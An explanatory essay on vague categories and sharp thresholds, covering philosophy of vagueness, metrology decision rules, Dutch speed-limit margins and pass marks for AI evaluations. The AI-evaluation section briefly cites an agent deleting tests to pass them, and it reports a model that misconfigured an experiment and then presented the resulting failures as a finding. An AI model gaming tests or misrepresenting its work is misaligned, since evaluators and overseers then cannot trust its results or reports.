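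In 1998 Rosanna Keefe found that these numbers lack a feature that physical measurements, such as those of length and temperature, depend on. Any two rods can be ordered by length, since one is at least as long as the other. Many vague categories do not allow such an ordering. If one person is better at mathematics and another at reading people, there may be no answer as to which is more intelligent, or whether they are equally so.

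Keefe's other objection is that the rules for "not", "and" and "or" require one uniquely correct set of numbers, and it is implausible that there is one. A rod's length can be given as 1000 millimetres or 39.37 inches, and the choice changes nothing about the rod. But if we square all the degrees of tallness, every man keeps his place in the order, while the man at 0.5 moves to 0.25. "He is tall" and "he is not tall" were both true of him to degree 0.5, but now the first is true to degree 0.25 and the second to 0.75. These results are incompatible, so at most one set of numbers can be right, and it is hard to say what in the use of "tall" could decide between them.

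Keefe suspected that degree theorists had confused having more of a quantity, such as height, with degrees of truth. A man of 2.1 metres has more height than a man of 2 metres, but "he is tall" is no truer of him. Likewise, one rod can exceed one metre by more than another does, but "it is at least one metre long" is no truer of it.

A degree theorist can reply that the numerical degrees are only a model, as a many-sided polygon is of a circle. That use is reasonable, but a theorist who adopts it can no longer claim that any man is tall to degree 0.5 rather than 0.45.

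### A threshold that varies

The French mathematician Émile Borel treated the heap as a statistical problem in 1907. The history of mathematics website MacTutor quotes him asking whether 325,647 grains could fail to make a pile when 325,648 do. Borel thought such questions were "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", and proposed describing people's verdicts with the bell curve that scientists use for measurement errors.

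Paul Égré's entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the idea with a threshold for "tall" that varies around 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that a man counts as tall is the chance that his height exceeds the threshold. This chance rises smoothly with height, by at most 0.8 percentage points per millimetre. The next table applies this model to five men, along with the supervaluationist's cut-offs and the degrees of truth from the examples above.

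| Height (cm) | "He is tall" on every cut-off from 175 to 185 | Degree of truth | Chance that the height exceeds the varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | False | 0 | 2% |
| 178 | Neither | 0.3 | 34% |
| 180 | Neither | 0.5 | 50% |
| 183 | Neither | 0.8 | 73% |
| 190 | True | 1 | 98% |

People usually judge height by eye, so when they judge that someone is tall, both the height and the threshold are uncertain. If errors of eyesight have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and are independent of the threshold, whose standard deviation is 5, the combined standard deviation is the square root of 5² + 3², or about 5.8 centimetres. A perfect gauge would reduce this to 5, and the band within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre would shrink from 11.4 centimetres on each side to 9.8. Better measurement could not narrow the band further. For "at least one metre" the threshold does not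 vary, so all the uncertainty comes from the measurement.

Experiments support the idea that thresholds vary. In a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and individuals gave inconsistent answers. Other researchers have found that people's height affects whom they call tall, and their age affects whom they call old. The philosopher Diana Raffman reports that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Many people also accept that a man of middling height is "tall and not tall". This fits degree theory, which treats the contradiction as half true, better than supervaluationism, which treats it as false wherever the line is drawn.

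These results describe how people classify things. An epistemicist can accept all of them and treat the classifications as guesses about a hidden boundary, while a supervaluationist can take the same spread to show which cut-offs speakers find acceptable. Égré thinks the best description combines open meanings with imperfect knowledge.

The model's clearest advantage is that it explains how vague words are useful. Learning that Safia is taller than 173 centimetres rules out every height up to 173, whereas learning that she is tall makes greater heights more likely without completely ruling out any height. A listener can use that information even if neither they nor the speaker has a number in mind.

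### Borderline cases of borderline cases

If "tall" has no exact boundary, sorting people into tall, borderline and not tall requires two boundaries instead of one, and neither seems any easier to draw. In Michael Dummett's example, someone could introduce the word "eminence" for whatever is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain, but some things would then be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences.

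Each round of adding a borderline group at every boundary doubles the number of boundaries. In a row of 401 men whose heights go from 160 to 200 centimetres in one-millimetre steps, there are 400 places for a boundary, but after nine rounds there would be 512 boundaries. The supervaluationist faces a version of the problem, since the set of acceptable cut-offs has no obvious first and last member. So does the degree theorist, who has to say which man is the shortest to be tall to degree 1. Égré's model has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 5, and people's habits do not fix those numbers exactly either.

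Most philosophers of vagueness take this hierarchy as a plain fact, but Wright (2010) argues in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* that it does not exist. Wright (1975) had already pointed out in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* that a category can have borderline cases without blurred edges, two ideas that the hierarchy conflates. Suppose a definition counts natural pearls from oysters as pearls, excludes plastic ones and does not settle the status of artificial pearls with the right chemistry. Those artificial pearls are borderline cases, but there is a sharp line on either side of them.

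One reason to believe in the hierarchy is that the change from tall to not tall along a row of men seems perfectly smooth. Layers of borderline cases are supposed to explain this by keeping the contrasting groups apart. Wright replies that no vocabulary could describe every stage of a smooth change completely:

1. Suppose that somebody has described every man in the row fully and correctly, and that neighbours never get incompatible descriptions, although the two ends do.
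2. Pick two men with incompatible descriptions who stand as close together as any such pair. They are not neighbours, so look at the man next to the first of them, on the side of the other.
3. If the first man's description is also true of his neighbour, the other man's description is false of the neighbour. But the neighbour's own description is compatible with it, so it has left something out.
4. If the first man's description is not true of his neighbour, there is an abrupt change between them.

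The supposition fails either way, and adding borderline categories doesn't change that. If neighbouring cases only need compatible descriptions, exact words are enough. In Wright's example, a boy grows from 5 feet to 6 feet, and we can describe him as exactly 5 feet tall, then as 5 feet give or take an inch, then as exactly 5 feet 1 inch, and so on.

Wright thinks Dummett's example also fails. Nobody has tried using "eminence", so the claim that it would be vague is a prediction about how people would use it. Adding a word can also change how people use the old ones. A child with separate bins for red and blue bricks may put some purplish bricks in each, then move them when given a purple bin. Any doubt about which bricks belong in the purple bin would then be about three new categories, so it would not show that the original "red" had borderline cases of borderline cases.

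Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that "borderline" is itself a vague word and can appear in its own sorites argument. Critics have noted that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases, but a phrase can have a meaning even if few people use it, as "a million million" does. Wright's arguments remove the main reasons for believing in an endless series of categories, but they do not give the borderline cases an exact edge, so adding a third bin for those cases would not help a sorter. Teller's example of John's arrival home suggests a more practical attitude, since people need only decide which answers are good enough for their purposes.

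Wright proposes neither asserting nor denying that the row has a last tall man. This requires intuitionistic logic, in which showing that something's absence leads to a contradiction does not prove that it exists. A person can then reject the tolerance premise, because it leads to a falsehood, without having to accept that one millimetre makes the difference. But they must also give up the claim to know that every man is either tall or not.

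### Models that fail gradually

Vague boundaries may be useful for more than conveying rough information. In *Vagueness from the Breakdown of Fault-Tolerant Models*, Muthukrishnan (2024) looks for their purpose in physics, where one might expect people to have removed vagueness if it were useless.

The main example is a star with a small inner planet and a large outer one, like the Sun with the Earth and Jupiter. A two-body model ignores the outer planet and gives the inner planet an elliptical orbit. A three-body model includes the outer planet and gives a more complicated orbit. The two models nearly agree if the outer planet is light and far away, but clearly differ if it is heavy and close. If the outer planet's mass is increased a few grams at a time, nothing in Newton's physics determines the gram at which the two-body model stops being a good description.

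Muthukrishnan finds all the usual signs of vagueness here and connects them with properties that engineers want in a bridge:

- A bridge should not fall when one more person steps on it. A model should likewise survive a tiny change in what it describes, which gives us the tolerance premise.
- An overloaded bridge should crack before it collapses. A model that is failing but still useful gives us borderline cases.
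- Engineers should be able to patch the cracks. Physicists patch the two-body model by letting the shape of the ellipse change slowly over time, and the patched model also fails gradually, which gives us higher-order vagueness.

Everyday words work the same way, according to Muthukrishnan. "Bald" and "not bald" form a crude model of people's hair, which works well at the extremes but is less useful in the middle. Phrases such as "kind of tall" patch such models, and when they fail, people can say "kind of sort of tall".

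A physicist could remove the vagueness by setting a limit, such as requiring that the two orbits never differ by more than 1,000 kilometres. That limit would suit some purposes and not others, since someone landing a spacecraft needs a closer match than someone drawing a diagram. One might object that the vagueness comes from the everyday word "approximately", not from physics. Muthukrishnan replies that this assumes what is in dispute, because the behaviour of models might equally explain why "approximately" is vague.

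The proposal explains what soft edges are for and is compatible with more than one theory of what they are. It also fits the steel rod. "At least one metre" is exact as long as we treat the rod as having a single length. Treating it this way is a model that works well at the scale of millimetres and gradually fails towards the scale of atoms. Muthukrishnan makes a similar point about Jupiter, which has no single exact mass because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to it.

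### What a perfect gauge would do

All these accounts agree that a height gauge cannot sort everyone into "tall" and "not tall" in a way that anyone could know to be exactly right. They give different reasons:

| Account | What prevents exact sorting | What a perfect gauge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Nobody can know where the boundary is | Everyone's exact height, but not the boundary |
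| Supervaluationism | Acceptable boundaries give some people different verdicts | Certainty about which side of any chosen cut-off a person is on |
| Degree theories | Some people are tall only to a degree | The exact height that determines the degree |
| Probabilistic accounts | The threshold varies between judgements | Less spread in the verdicts, but not zero |
| Muthukrishnan's account | "Tall" and "not tall" form a rough model that fails gradually | A more detailed description of the cases where it fails |

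Epistemicism has the odd consequence that a gauge could sort everyone correctly as tall or not tall without anyone being able to know that it did. If "tall" begins at exactly 1803 millimetres, a perfect gauge with a line at 1803 would do this, and someone may already have built one. On the other accounts there is no such line, except in the supervaluationist's sense that there is one but no particular height is definitely it.

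The accounts agree that "at least one metre" sets an exact threshold. A perfect gauge would therefore sort every object except those so close to one metre that they have no single length to compare with it.

People who need a yes-or-no answer about a vague category often choose a numerical threshold. A law may define an adult as someone aged 18 or over, and a theme park may require children to be at least 1.2 metres tall to go on a ride. Measurement can then settle most cases. But the threshold replaces the original category, and it can be a bad choice however accurately staff apply it. If the safety bar can't hold a child who is 1.2 metres tall, a better gauge will not make the ride safer.

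## How testing laboratories pass and fail objects near a limit

Laboratories that test water, food or machine parts regularly have to decide what to do with objects that measure close to a numerical limit set by a law or contract. Their customers usually want a verdict even for an unresolved case. The main international guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) wrote and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes.

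### Two limits and a rule that connects them

The guide distinguishes the specification limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. If a regulation allows waste water to contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre, a sample conforms if it actually contains no more than that, whatever the reading. The laboratory passes the sample if the reading is no higher than the acceptance limit. A decision rule links the two limits by stating how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty. Any gap between the limits is called a guard band.

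A reading gives a probability that the sample conforms. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve and that nobody knew much about the sample beforehand. For an upper limit *T*, a reading *y* and a standard uncertainty *u*, this conformance probability is

Φ((*T* − *y*)/*u*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. The mercury limit is one of the guide's own examples. If we assume that *u* is 0.5 nanograms per litre, the formula gives:

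| Reading (ng/L) | (*T* − *y*)/*u* | Probability that the sample conforms |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 2 | 98% |
| 9.5 | 1 | 84% |
| 10.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10.5 | −1 | 16% |
| 11.0 | −2 | 2% |

To set an acceptance limit, the laboratory chooses the probability it wants and solves for *y*. For 95 per cent, (*T* − *y*)/*u* must be about 1.645, so the acceptance limit is 10 − 1.645 × 0.5, or about 9.18. For 99 per cent it is about 8.84. The multiplier was 1.96 for the row of rods because the sorter guarded against errors in both directions, with a 2.5 per cent chance of each. Here the laboratory guards only against passing a sample that contains too much mercury, so it can allow a 5 per cent chance of that error.

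For a lower limit, *y* and *T* change places. In another of the guide's examples, a drinks container must withstand at least 490 kilopascals of pressure. A laboratory fills one with water until it bursts at 509.7 kilopascals, with *u* = 8.6 kilopascals. The probability that the container conformed is 99 per cent.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The simplest decision rule, simple acceptance, sets the acceptance limit equal to the specification limit. If the upper limit is 10, the laboratory passes a sample measured at 9.9 and fails one measured at 10.1. The chance of a wrong verdict is as high as 50 per cent for readings very close to 10, so customers usually insist on a maximum uncertainty as well. For example, inspectors who check measuring instruments may have to keep twice the standard uncertainty below a third of the instrument's permitted error. Some electrical laboratories control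 their equipment and conditions so tightly that they treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible and never calculate it.

Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", because the maker and the customer both bear the consequences of mistakes. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, warn that this name can mislead when a specification has both a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the limits are −2 and +2, the reading is +2, and *u* is 4. The true value could easily lie below −2, and the probability that the object conforms is only 34 per cent.

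With guarded acceptance, the laboratory sets the acceptance limit inside the specification limit, as with the 9.18 for mercury. This suits a buyer for whom a bad item would be expensive or dangerous. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a high-grade 2-kilogram weight that laboratories use to check scales. Its mass may differ from the stated mass by up to 3 milligrams, and the measurement's 95 per cent range may extend at most 1 milligram to each side. If the range extends the full 1 milligram, the weight passes only if it measures within 2 milligrams of its stated mass.

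With guarded rejection, the acceptance limit lies outside the specification limit. This suits an authority that must prove a violation before it punishes anyone. The guide gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent, used where the speed limit is 100 kilometres per hour. The police need a reading of about 107 kilometres per hour for a 99.9 per cent probability that the driver was speeding.

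A regulator who wanted 95 per cent assurance that a factory had broken the mercury limit would need a reading of about 10.82 or higher. To show with the same assurance that it had complied, the factory would need a reading of about 9.18 or lower. Readings between these values fall in the undecided band, where neither side can prove its case. Guarded acceptance and guarded rejection set in advance which side wins these cases, without determining whether the factory actually complied.

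If each laboratory bases its guard band on its own uncertainty, the verdict may depend on which laboratory does the test. A less precise laboratory would need a higher reading to fail an athlete for doping. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this problem by using the same guard band everywhere, equal to 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty it accepts. ILAC, the international association for laboratory accreditation, gives this example in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019).

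### Rules with more than two verdicts

A laboratory can also report that a reading is too close to the limit for a definite pass or fail. ILAC describes a rule with four verdicts, usually with a guard band of 2*u* on each side of the specification limit. For mercury, a reading below 9 is a pass, one from 9 to 10 is a conditional pass, one from 10 to 11 is a conditional fail, and one above 11 is a fail. The next table compares this rule with the others, using 95 per cent assurance for the two guarded rules.

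| Reading (ng/L) | Simple acceptance | Guarded acceptance | Guarded rejection | Four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 9.5 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Conditional pass |
| 10.5 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Conditional fail |
| 11.5 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The same reading of 9.5, from the same sample and instrument, passes under one rule and fails under another. ILAC therefore expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on a rule before anyone measures. A new body, Global ACI, took over ILAC's work in January 2026, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, and JCGM's minutes from that month record a plan to publish a revision of these guidelines by the end of the year.

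BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, a standard for checking objects against limits, allows an inconclusive result but gives no rule for what to do next, so somebody still has to decide. One option is to measure again. The guide gives the example of a screening test for nandrolone, a steroid that farmers are banned from using to make animals grow faster. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre because some animals produce a little naturally. Samples measured at 2.37 or more are treated as suspect and go on to a confirmation procedure.

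If errors are random and independent, averaging four readings halves *u*. For mercury, this narrows the undecided band from 9.18–10.82 to 9.59–10.41. Averaging does not reduce an error that every reading shares, such as the missing millimetres of a worn tape. The rule also has to fix the number of readings in advance. Suppose a sample really contains 10.5 nanograms per litre and the laboratory uses simple acceptance. The sample will pass a single reading 16 per cent of the time. If the laboratory measures again after each fail and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing within three readings rises to 40 per cent.

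### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

Metrologists define the consumer's risk as the probability that a bad item passes, since the buyer usually bears the loss. The producer's risk is the probability that a good item fails, which leaves the maker with something it cannot sell. Both risks depend on the items as well as the instrument. If a factory rarely makes anything close to the limit, even a poor instrument will seldom misclassify an item.

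The guide works through the case of a company that makes resistors of 1,500 ohms. A resistor conforms if its resistance is within 0.2 ohms of this figure. The machine's output follows a bell curve around 1,500 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so about 10 resistors in 100 do not conform. The company tests every resistor with a fast meter whose *u* is 0.04 ohms and passes those that read within 0.18 ohms of 1,500. On average, 100 resistors then turn out as follows:

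- Of the 90 good resistors, 83 pass and 7 fail.
- Of the 10 bad resistors, 1 passes and 9 fail.

Testing reduces the share of bad resistors among those sold from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but 7 of the 16 rejected resistors are good.

The figures below come from the same model with other acceptance limits, for 10,000 resistors, of which about 960 are bad.

| Passes if the reading is within | Bad resistors that pass | Good resistors that fail |
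|---|---|---|
| 0.28 ohms (guarded rejection) | 690 | 7 |
| 0.20 ohms (simple acceptance) | 190 | 370 |
| 0.18 ohms (the company's rule) | 100 | 690 |
| 0.12 ohms (guard band of 2*u*) | 5 | 2,480 |

With the same meter, the company can pass fewer bad resistors only by failing more good ones. The best choice depends on what each mistake costs. If selling a bad resistor costs as much as scrapping a good one, simple acceptance is the cheapest of these four rules. If it costs ten times as much, the company's own rule is cheapest, and if it costs a hundred times as much, the guard band of 2*u* is cheapest.

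Measuring the resistors does not reveal these costs, so JCGM describes the choices of both limits as "business or policy decisions". Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, also treat evaluating uncertainty as a technical task and choosing a decision rule as a business one.

The risk for a particular item can also be much larger than the average risk. The company's rule lets through bad resistors only about 1 per cent of the time, but a resistor that reads exactly 1,500.18 ohms has about a 16 per cent chance of being bad. The guide calculates this figure using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, to combine the reading with what the company knows about its machine. If the company knew nothing else, a reading at the specification limit of 1,500.20 ohms would give a conformance probability of 50 per cent. The probability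 rises to about 70 per cent because the machine makes more resistors just inside the limit than just outside it.

### What a smaller uncertainty is worth

A better meter can reduce both risks at once. If the company halves *u* to 0.02 ohms and uses simple acceptance, about 110 bad resistors pass and 160 good ones fail, compared with 190 and 370 before.

Reducing measurement uncertainty can lower one risk much more than the other. In the guide's example, the specification limits lie three standard deviations from the centre of the production process, so only about 3 items in 1,000 are bad. Dividing the measurement's standard uncertainty *u* by five reduces the producer's risk under simple acceptance from about 1.5 per cent to 0.07 per cent. It reduces the consumer's risk only from about 0.1 per cent to 0.04 per cent, because there were few bad items to begin with. Whether the improvement is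 worth buying depends on its price and the cost of the mistakes it prevents. A more consistent production process would also reduce both risks, and might be cheaper.

With guarded acceptance, a smaller *u* also moves the acceptance limit closer to the specification limit. Halving *u* for mercury raises the 95 per cent acceptance limit from 9.18 to 9.59. A factory whose water contains 9.4 therefore has a reason to pay for a better laboratory.

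Buyers do not always benefit when a supplier measures more precisely, as Greenwood and colleagues point out for the 2-kilogram weight. A buyer who knows only that the weight passed will treat it as exactly 2 kilograms. At the largest permitted measurement uncertainty, a 95 per cent range of 1 milligram on each side, accepted weights read within 2 milligrams of 2 kilograms, and the buyer's standard uncertainty is about 1.3 milligrams. If the supplier narrows the range to 0.3 milligrams on each side, it can sell weights that read up to 2.7 milligrams off, and the buyer's uncertainty rises to about 1.6 milligrams.

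### Verdicts that a second reading can reverse

No procedure that always stops can be right about every value on a continuous scale. A laboratory can still reach a verdict every time, because it applies the acceptance limit to a reading, which is a finite string of digits. If the display has two decimal places, the laboratory can pass every sample that reads 9.17 or less and fail the rest. A reading of 9.18 would give a slightly less than 95 per cent chance that the sample complies. This rule puts a known limit on the chance of error for each sample that passes, provided that the laboratory's model of the errors is correct.

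However, repeating a test can change the verdict. Suppose a sample really contains 9.0 nanograms per litre, which is comfortably within the limit. If all the error is random, the sample passes about 64 per cent of the time, and two independent readings give opposite verdicts 46 per cent of the time, even if neither laboratory makes a mistake. A comparison with a margin also gives different reports on different days, but both of those reports are true, whereas a laboratory that fails this sample has reached the wrong verdict.

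The method also requires each object to have what the guide calls an "essentially unique true value". The mercury concentration in a well-mixed sample is nearly enough a single value to qualify. A steel rod with uneven ends has a range of lengths, and if the specification limit falls within that range, the rod doesn't meet the requirement until the customer says which length matters.

### Speed limits in the Netherlands

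The Dutch Supreme Court has held that the speed limit applies to the speed someone actually drove, not to the measured speed, which is the guide's distinction between true and measured values. The *Aanwijzing meting snelheidsoverschrijdingen* (2022), a directive from the College van procureurs-generaal, the prosecution service's governing board, therefore requires the police to subtract the largest error that the equipment may have. The deduction is 3 kilometres per hour for readings up to 100 and 3 per cent, rounded up, for higher readings.

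The directive then adds another margin, under which the police act only if the corrected speed exceeds the limit by at least 4 kilometres per hour.

| Speed limit (km/h) | Camera setting | Deduction for error | Corrected speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 | 3 | 54 |
| 100 | 108 | 4 | 104 |
| 130 | 139 | 5 | 134 |

A driver measured at 56 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone has a corrected speed of 53 but gets no fine. The deduction allows for instrument error, while the additional margin of 4 kilometres per hour is a policy choice. On roads with a limit of 130, that margin used to be smaller, although the deduction was also 5. Cameras there were set to 136 under the 2015 version of the rules in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2015), which left a margin of only 1 kilometre per hour, compared with 4 now.

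Some drivers argue on appeal that they were only a few kilometres per hour over the limit. The standard reply from the prosecution service, the Openbaar Ministerie (2023), is that the police have already corrected the measured speed.

### Why laws draw exact lines

With a speed limit of 50, drivers can check their own speed and the police have less room to favour anyone. If the law instead required "a safe speed", which is a vague category, drivers could not always tell in advance whether they were obeying it, and two judges might treat the same speed differently. The directive's stated aim is uniform enforcement. These benefits come from having a single known limit, which has to be set at some number, so the argument does not depend on showing that 50 is better than 49 or 51.

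The usual objection is that an exact line treats nearly identical cases differently. In a 50 zone, a driver who measures 57 gets a fine and one who measures 56 does not, although their driving is almost equally dangerous. The line can also penalize the safer driver, since driving at 58 on an empty road at dawn may be safer than driving at 49 past a school in fog. Where a limit does not suit a road, the directive calls for talks with the road authority about changing the limit or redesigning the road.

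An exact numerical limit can still leave doubt about which objects meet it. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, discusses an Ontario regulation that forbids people in and around Ottawa to catch a bullfrog unless its tibia is at least 5 centimetres long. The drafters may have specified a length to avoid vague terms such as "large bullfrog". But one of a frog's two tibias may be longer than 5 centimetres and the other shorter, and a curved tibia might measure 4 centimetres against a ruler and 6 with a tape. Endicott argues that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law, that courts therefore cannot always decide like cases alike, and that judges have a separate duty to settle disputes that the law leaves open.

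This is evidence that careful drafting cannot remove every doubtful case, but it is not a reason to avoid numbers. The 5-centimetre rule leaves doubt mainly about frogs with odd legs, whereas "large" would leave doubt about every middle-sized frog. Adding a sentence to the regulation on how to measure a curved tibia would settle one of Endicott's cases.

Exact limits are easiest to justify when many similar decisions have to be made quickly and the number is a reasonable guide to what the law is meant to prevent. They are harder to justify when the number is a poor guide, and a vague rule can then help. Dutch law has such a rule alongside its speed limits. A 2001 judgment cited in the directive held that drivers must always control their speed so that they can notice road signs in time to obey them. A driver going 49 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone could break that rule in thick fog.

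## Grading AI answers and setting a pass mark on a test

Somebody testing an AI system usually grades each answer, often by a vague category such as "helpful", and then compares the share of good answers with a pass mark, which is a sharp threshold. Asking more questions can help show whether a share close to the pass mark is above or below it, but it doesn't help the grader decide whether a borderline answer counts as helpful.

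### When careful graders disagree

Some answers are easy to grade. If the question is 17 × 23, 391 is correct and everything else is wrong. But suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lower their blood pressure, and it gives accurate advice about salt and exercise without suggesting a visit to a doctor. Two graders who have read every word may disagree about whether this answer is helpful, without either making a mistake.

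"Cheated" also has borderline cases. An AI agent told to make a program pass its tests clearly cheats if it deletes the tests. If it finds a finished solution in an old copy of the project, and nobody told it not to look there, graders can reasonably disagree about whether it cheated.

Outside arithmetic, it can even be doubtful whether an answer is correct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave problems from real software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model from Anthropic. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the model's code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. When staff reviewed some of the code by hand, none of it was fit to add to the project without changes. Models have become much better at programming since then, but code that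 passes the tests still may not be ready to use.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why an instruction may have no single correct response. An ambiguous instruction lacks the context needed to tell what its author meant, while a vague one relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". "Solve this software problem" is ambiguous between METR's two standards, and the evaluator can fix that by naming one. A longer definition of "stereotype" may reduce borderline cases but is unlikely to remove them all.

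### What a forced yes or no hides

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a grader could reasonably give an answer more than one rating. This matters for AI graders, language models that grade the output of other models, because developers usually check them by comparing their ratings with people's. Developers usually make those people pick a single rating even when two seem acceptable, which the paper calls forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which the grader marks every rating that could reasonably apply.

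Forced choice loses information. Suppose that 100 people grade one answer, and 60 choose "helpful" and 40 "not helpful". Very different groups could produce this result:

| | Accept only "helpful" | Accept only "not helpful" | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Group B | 20 | 0 | 80 |

If the 80 people in group B who accept both ratings split evenly when forced to choose, the group's total is also 60 to 40. But 40 people in group A reject "helpful", and nobody in group B does. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people choose, forced choices determine the response sets only if the form has an option for every case. A yes-or-no form would need a "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

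Forced choice can also make agreement look too low. Suppose a person and an AI grader judge 100 answers identically, with 35 clearly helpful, 35 clearly unhelpful, and 30 for which either rating would be acceptable. If each tosses a coin for those 30, they will match on about 15 of them, or about 85 answers in all. If the person always chooses "helpful" for those 30 and the AI grader always chooses "not helpful", they will match on only 70 answers.

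Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is about 0.70 for the coin-tossers and 0.45 for the pair with opposite habits, although the graders in each pair agree completely about which ratings are reasonable. Forcing graders to pick one rating can also make agreement look too high. For example, an AI grader that accepts only "helpful" will match a person who would accept either rating but tends to choose "helpful".

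To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. They asked each model for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. For people they had only forced choices, so they modelled the response sets by varying the probability that somebody who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. This probability varied widely among the AI graders, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries.

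The type of rating changed which AI grader ranked best. On the toxicity task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when the graders were compared with the modelled response sets, and Claude was 30 per cent worse at making the same filtering decisions as people. On the fluency task, the grader ranked first by one forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best grader did.

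The sizes of these effects depend on the modelled response sets. When people rarely considered a second rating acceptable, the best forced-choice measures did almost as well as response sets, and the gap became large only once the probability of their accepting a second rating reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The eight models are also out of date, but two graders with the same views can get a low agreement score whatever models are involved. Collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items recovered most of the lost performance.

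A "maybe" option lets the people who use the ratings choose how to treat doubtful cases. A children's website might remove any comment that at least a fifth of graders would accept as toxic, while a newspaper might remove only those that at least four fifths would. The option does not give "helpful" an exact boundary, since graders still have to decide when "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers.

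Another approach is to break a vague category into smaller questions, such as "Does the answer mention side effects?", but this doesn't always help an AI grader. The research organisation RAND compared five grading methods using five language models and four collections of expert-graded work, including persuasive essays and biology answers. A single rubric reduced the models' error more consistently than lists of items or separate criteria did.

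### A 17-point difference between two failures

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. If the only grades had been pass and fail, all six would have scored the same. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

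In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain the grades from an earlier round. A grade of 65 per cent means that the output met 65 per cent of the rubric items, and Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model only at 100 per cent. A standard this strict can hide a lot of progress, because a model can improve greatly and still rarely pass. Suppose that a rubric has 20 items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65 per cent per item, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 82 per cent it does so about once in 53, and at 97 per cent more than half the time.

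But a grade of 65 per cent doesn't mean that 65 per cent of the job is done. The items a model satisfies may be the easy ones, and a single mistake can spoil the rest. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

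The choice of tasks also affects the number of passes. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If evaluators remove the tasks that models can do, few passes will be left, however good the models become. The collection was also small, with 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so raising the grade on one task from 50 to 100 per cent would raise a simple average by 4.5 points.

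### How many questions a pass mark needs

Vague grades are easiest to set aside on a test whose answers are all clearly right or wrong. Suppose such a test has 500 independent questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent, and that a system would correctly answer 82 per cent of all questions of this kind. It deserves to pass, but it may do worse than usual on the 500 questions it happens to get. The standard uncertainty of its score, which statisticians call the standard error, is

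√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

The system needs 400 correct answers to pass and gets 410 on average. Its chance of failing is about 12 per cent by the bell-curve approximation and 11 per cent by an exact calculation with whole numbers of answers. A system with a true rate of 78 per cent should fail, but it passes 15 per cent of the time. The next table compares this test with one ten times as long.

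| True rate | Chance of passing with 500 questions | Chance of passing with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 15% | Less than 0.1% |
| 79% | 31% | 4% |
| 80% | 53% | 51% |
| 81% | 74% | 97% |
| 82% | 89% | More than 99.9% |

The longer test is much better at classifying systems whose true rate is above or below the pass mark. But a system whose true rate is exactly 80 per cent, like the rod of exactly 1000 millimetres, fails about half the time however many questions the test has.

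To plan a test, an evaluator can choose how wide an interval is acceptable and work out the number of questions:

1. A system with true rate *p* gets each question either right or wrong, so a single answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).
2. With *n* independent questions, the variance of the average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of this.
3. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so its half-width is *d* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).
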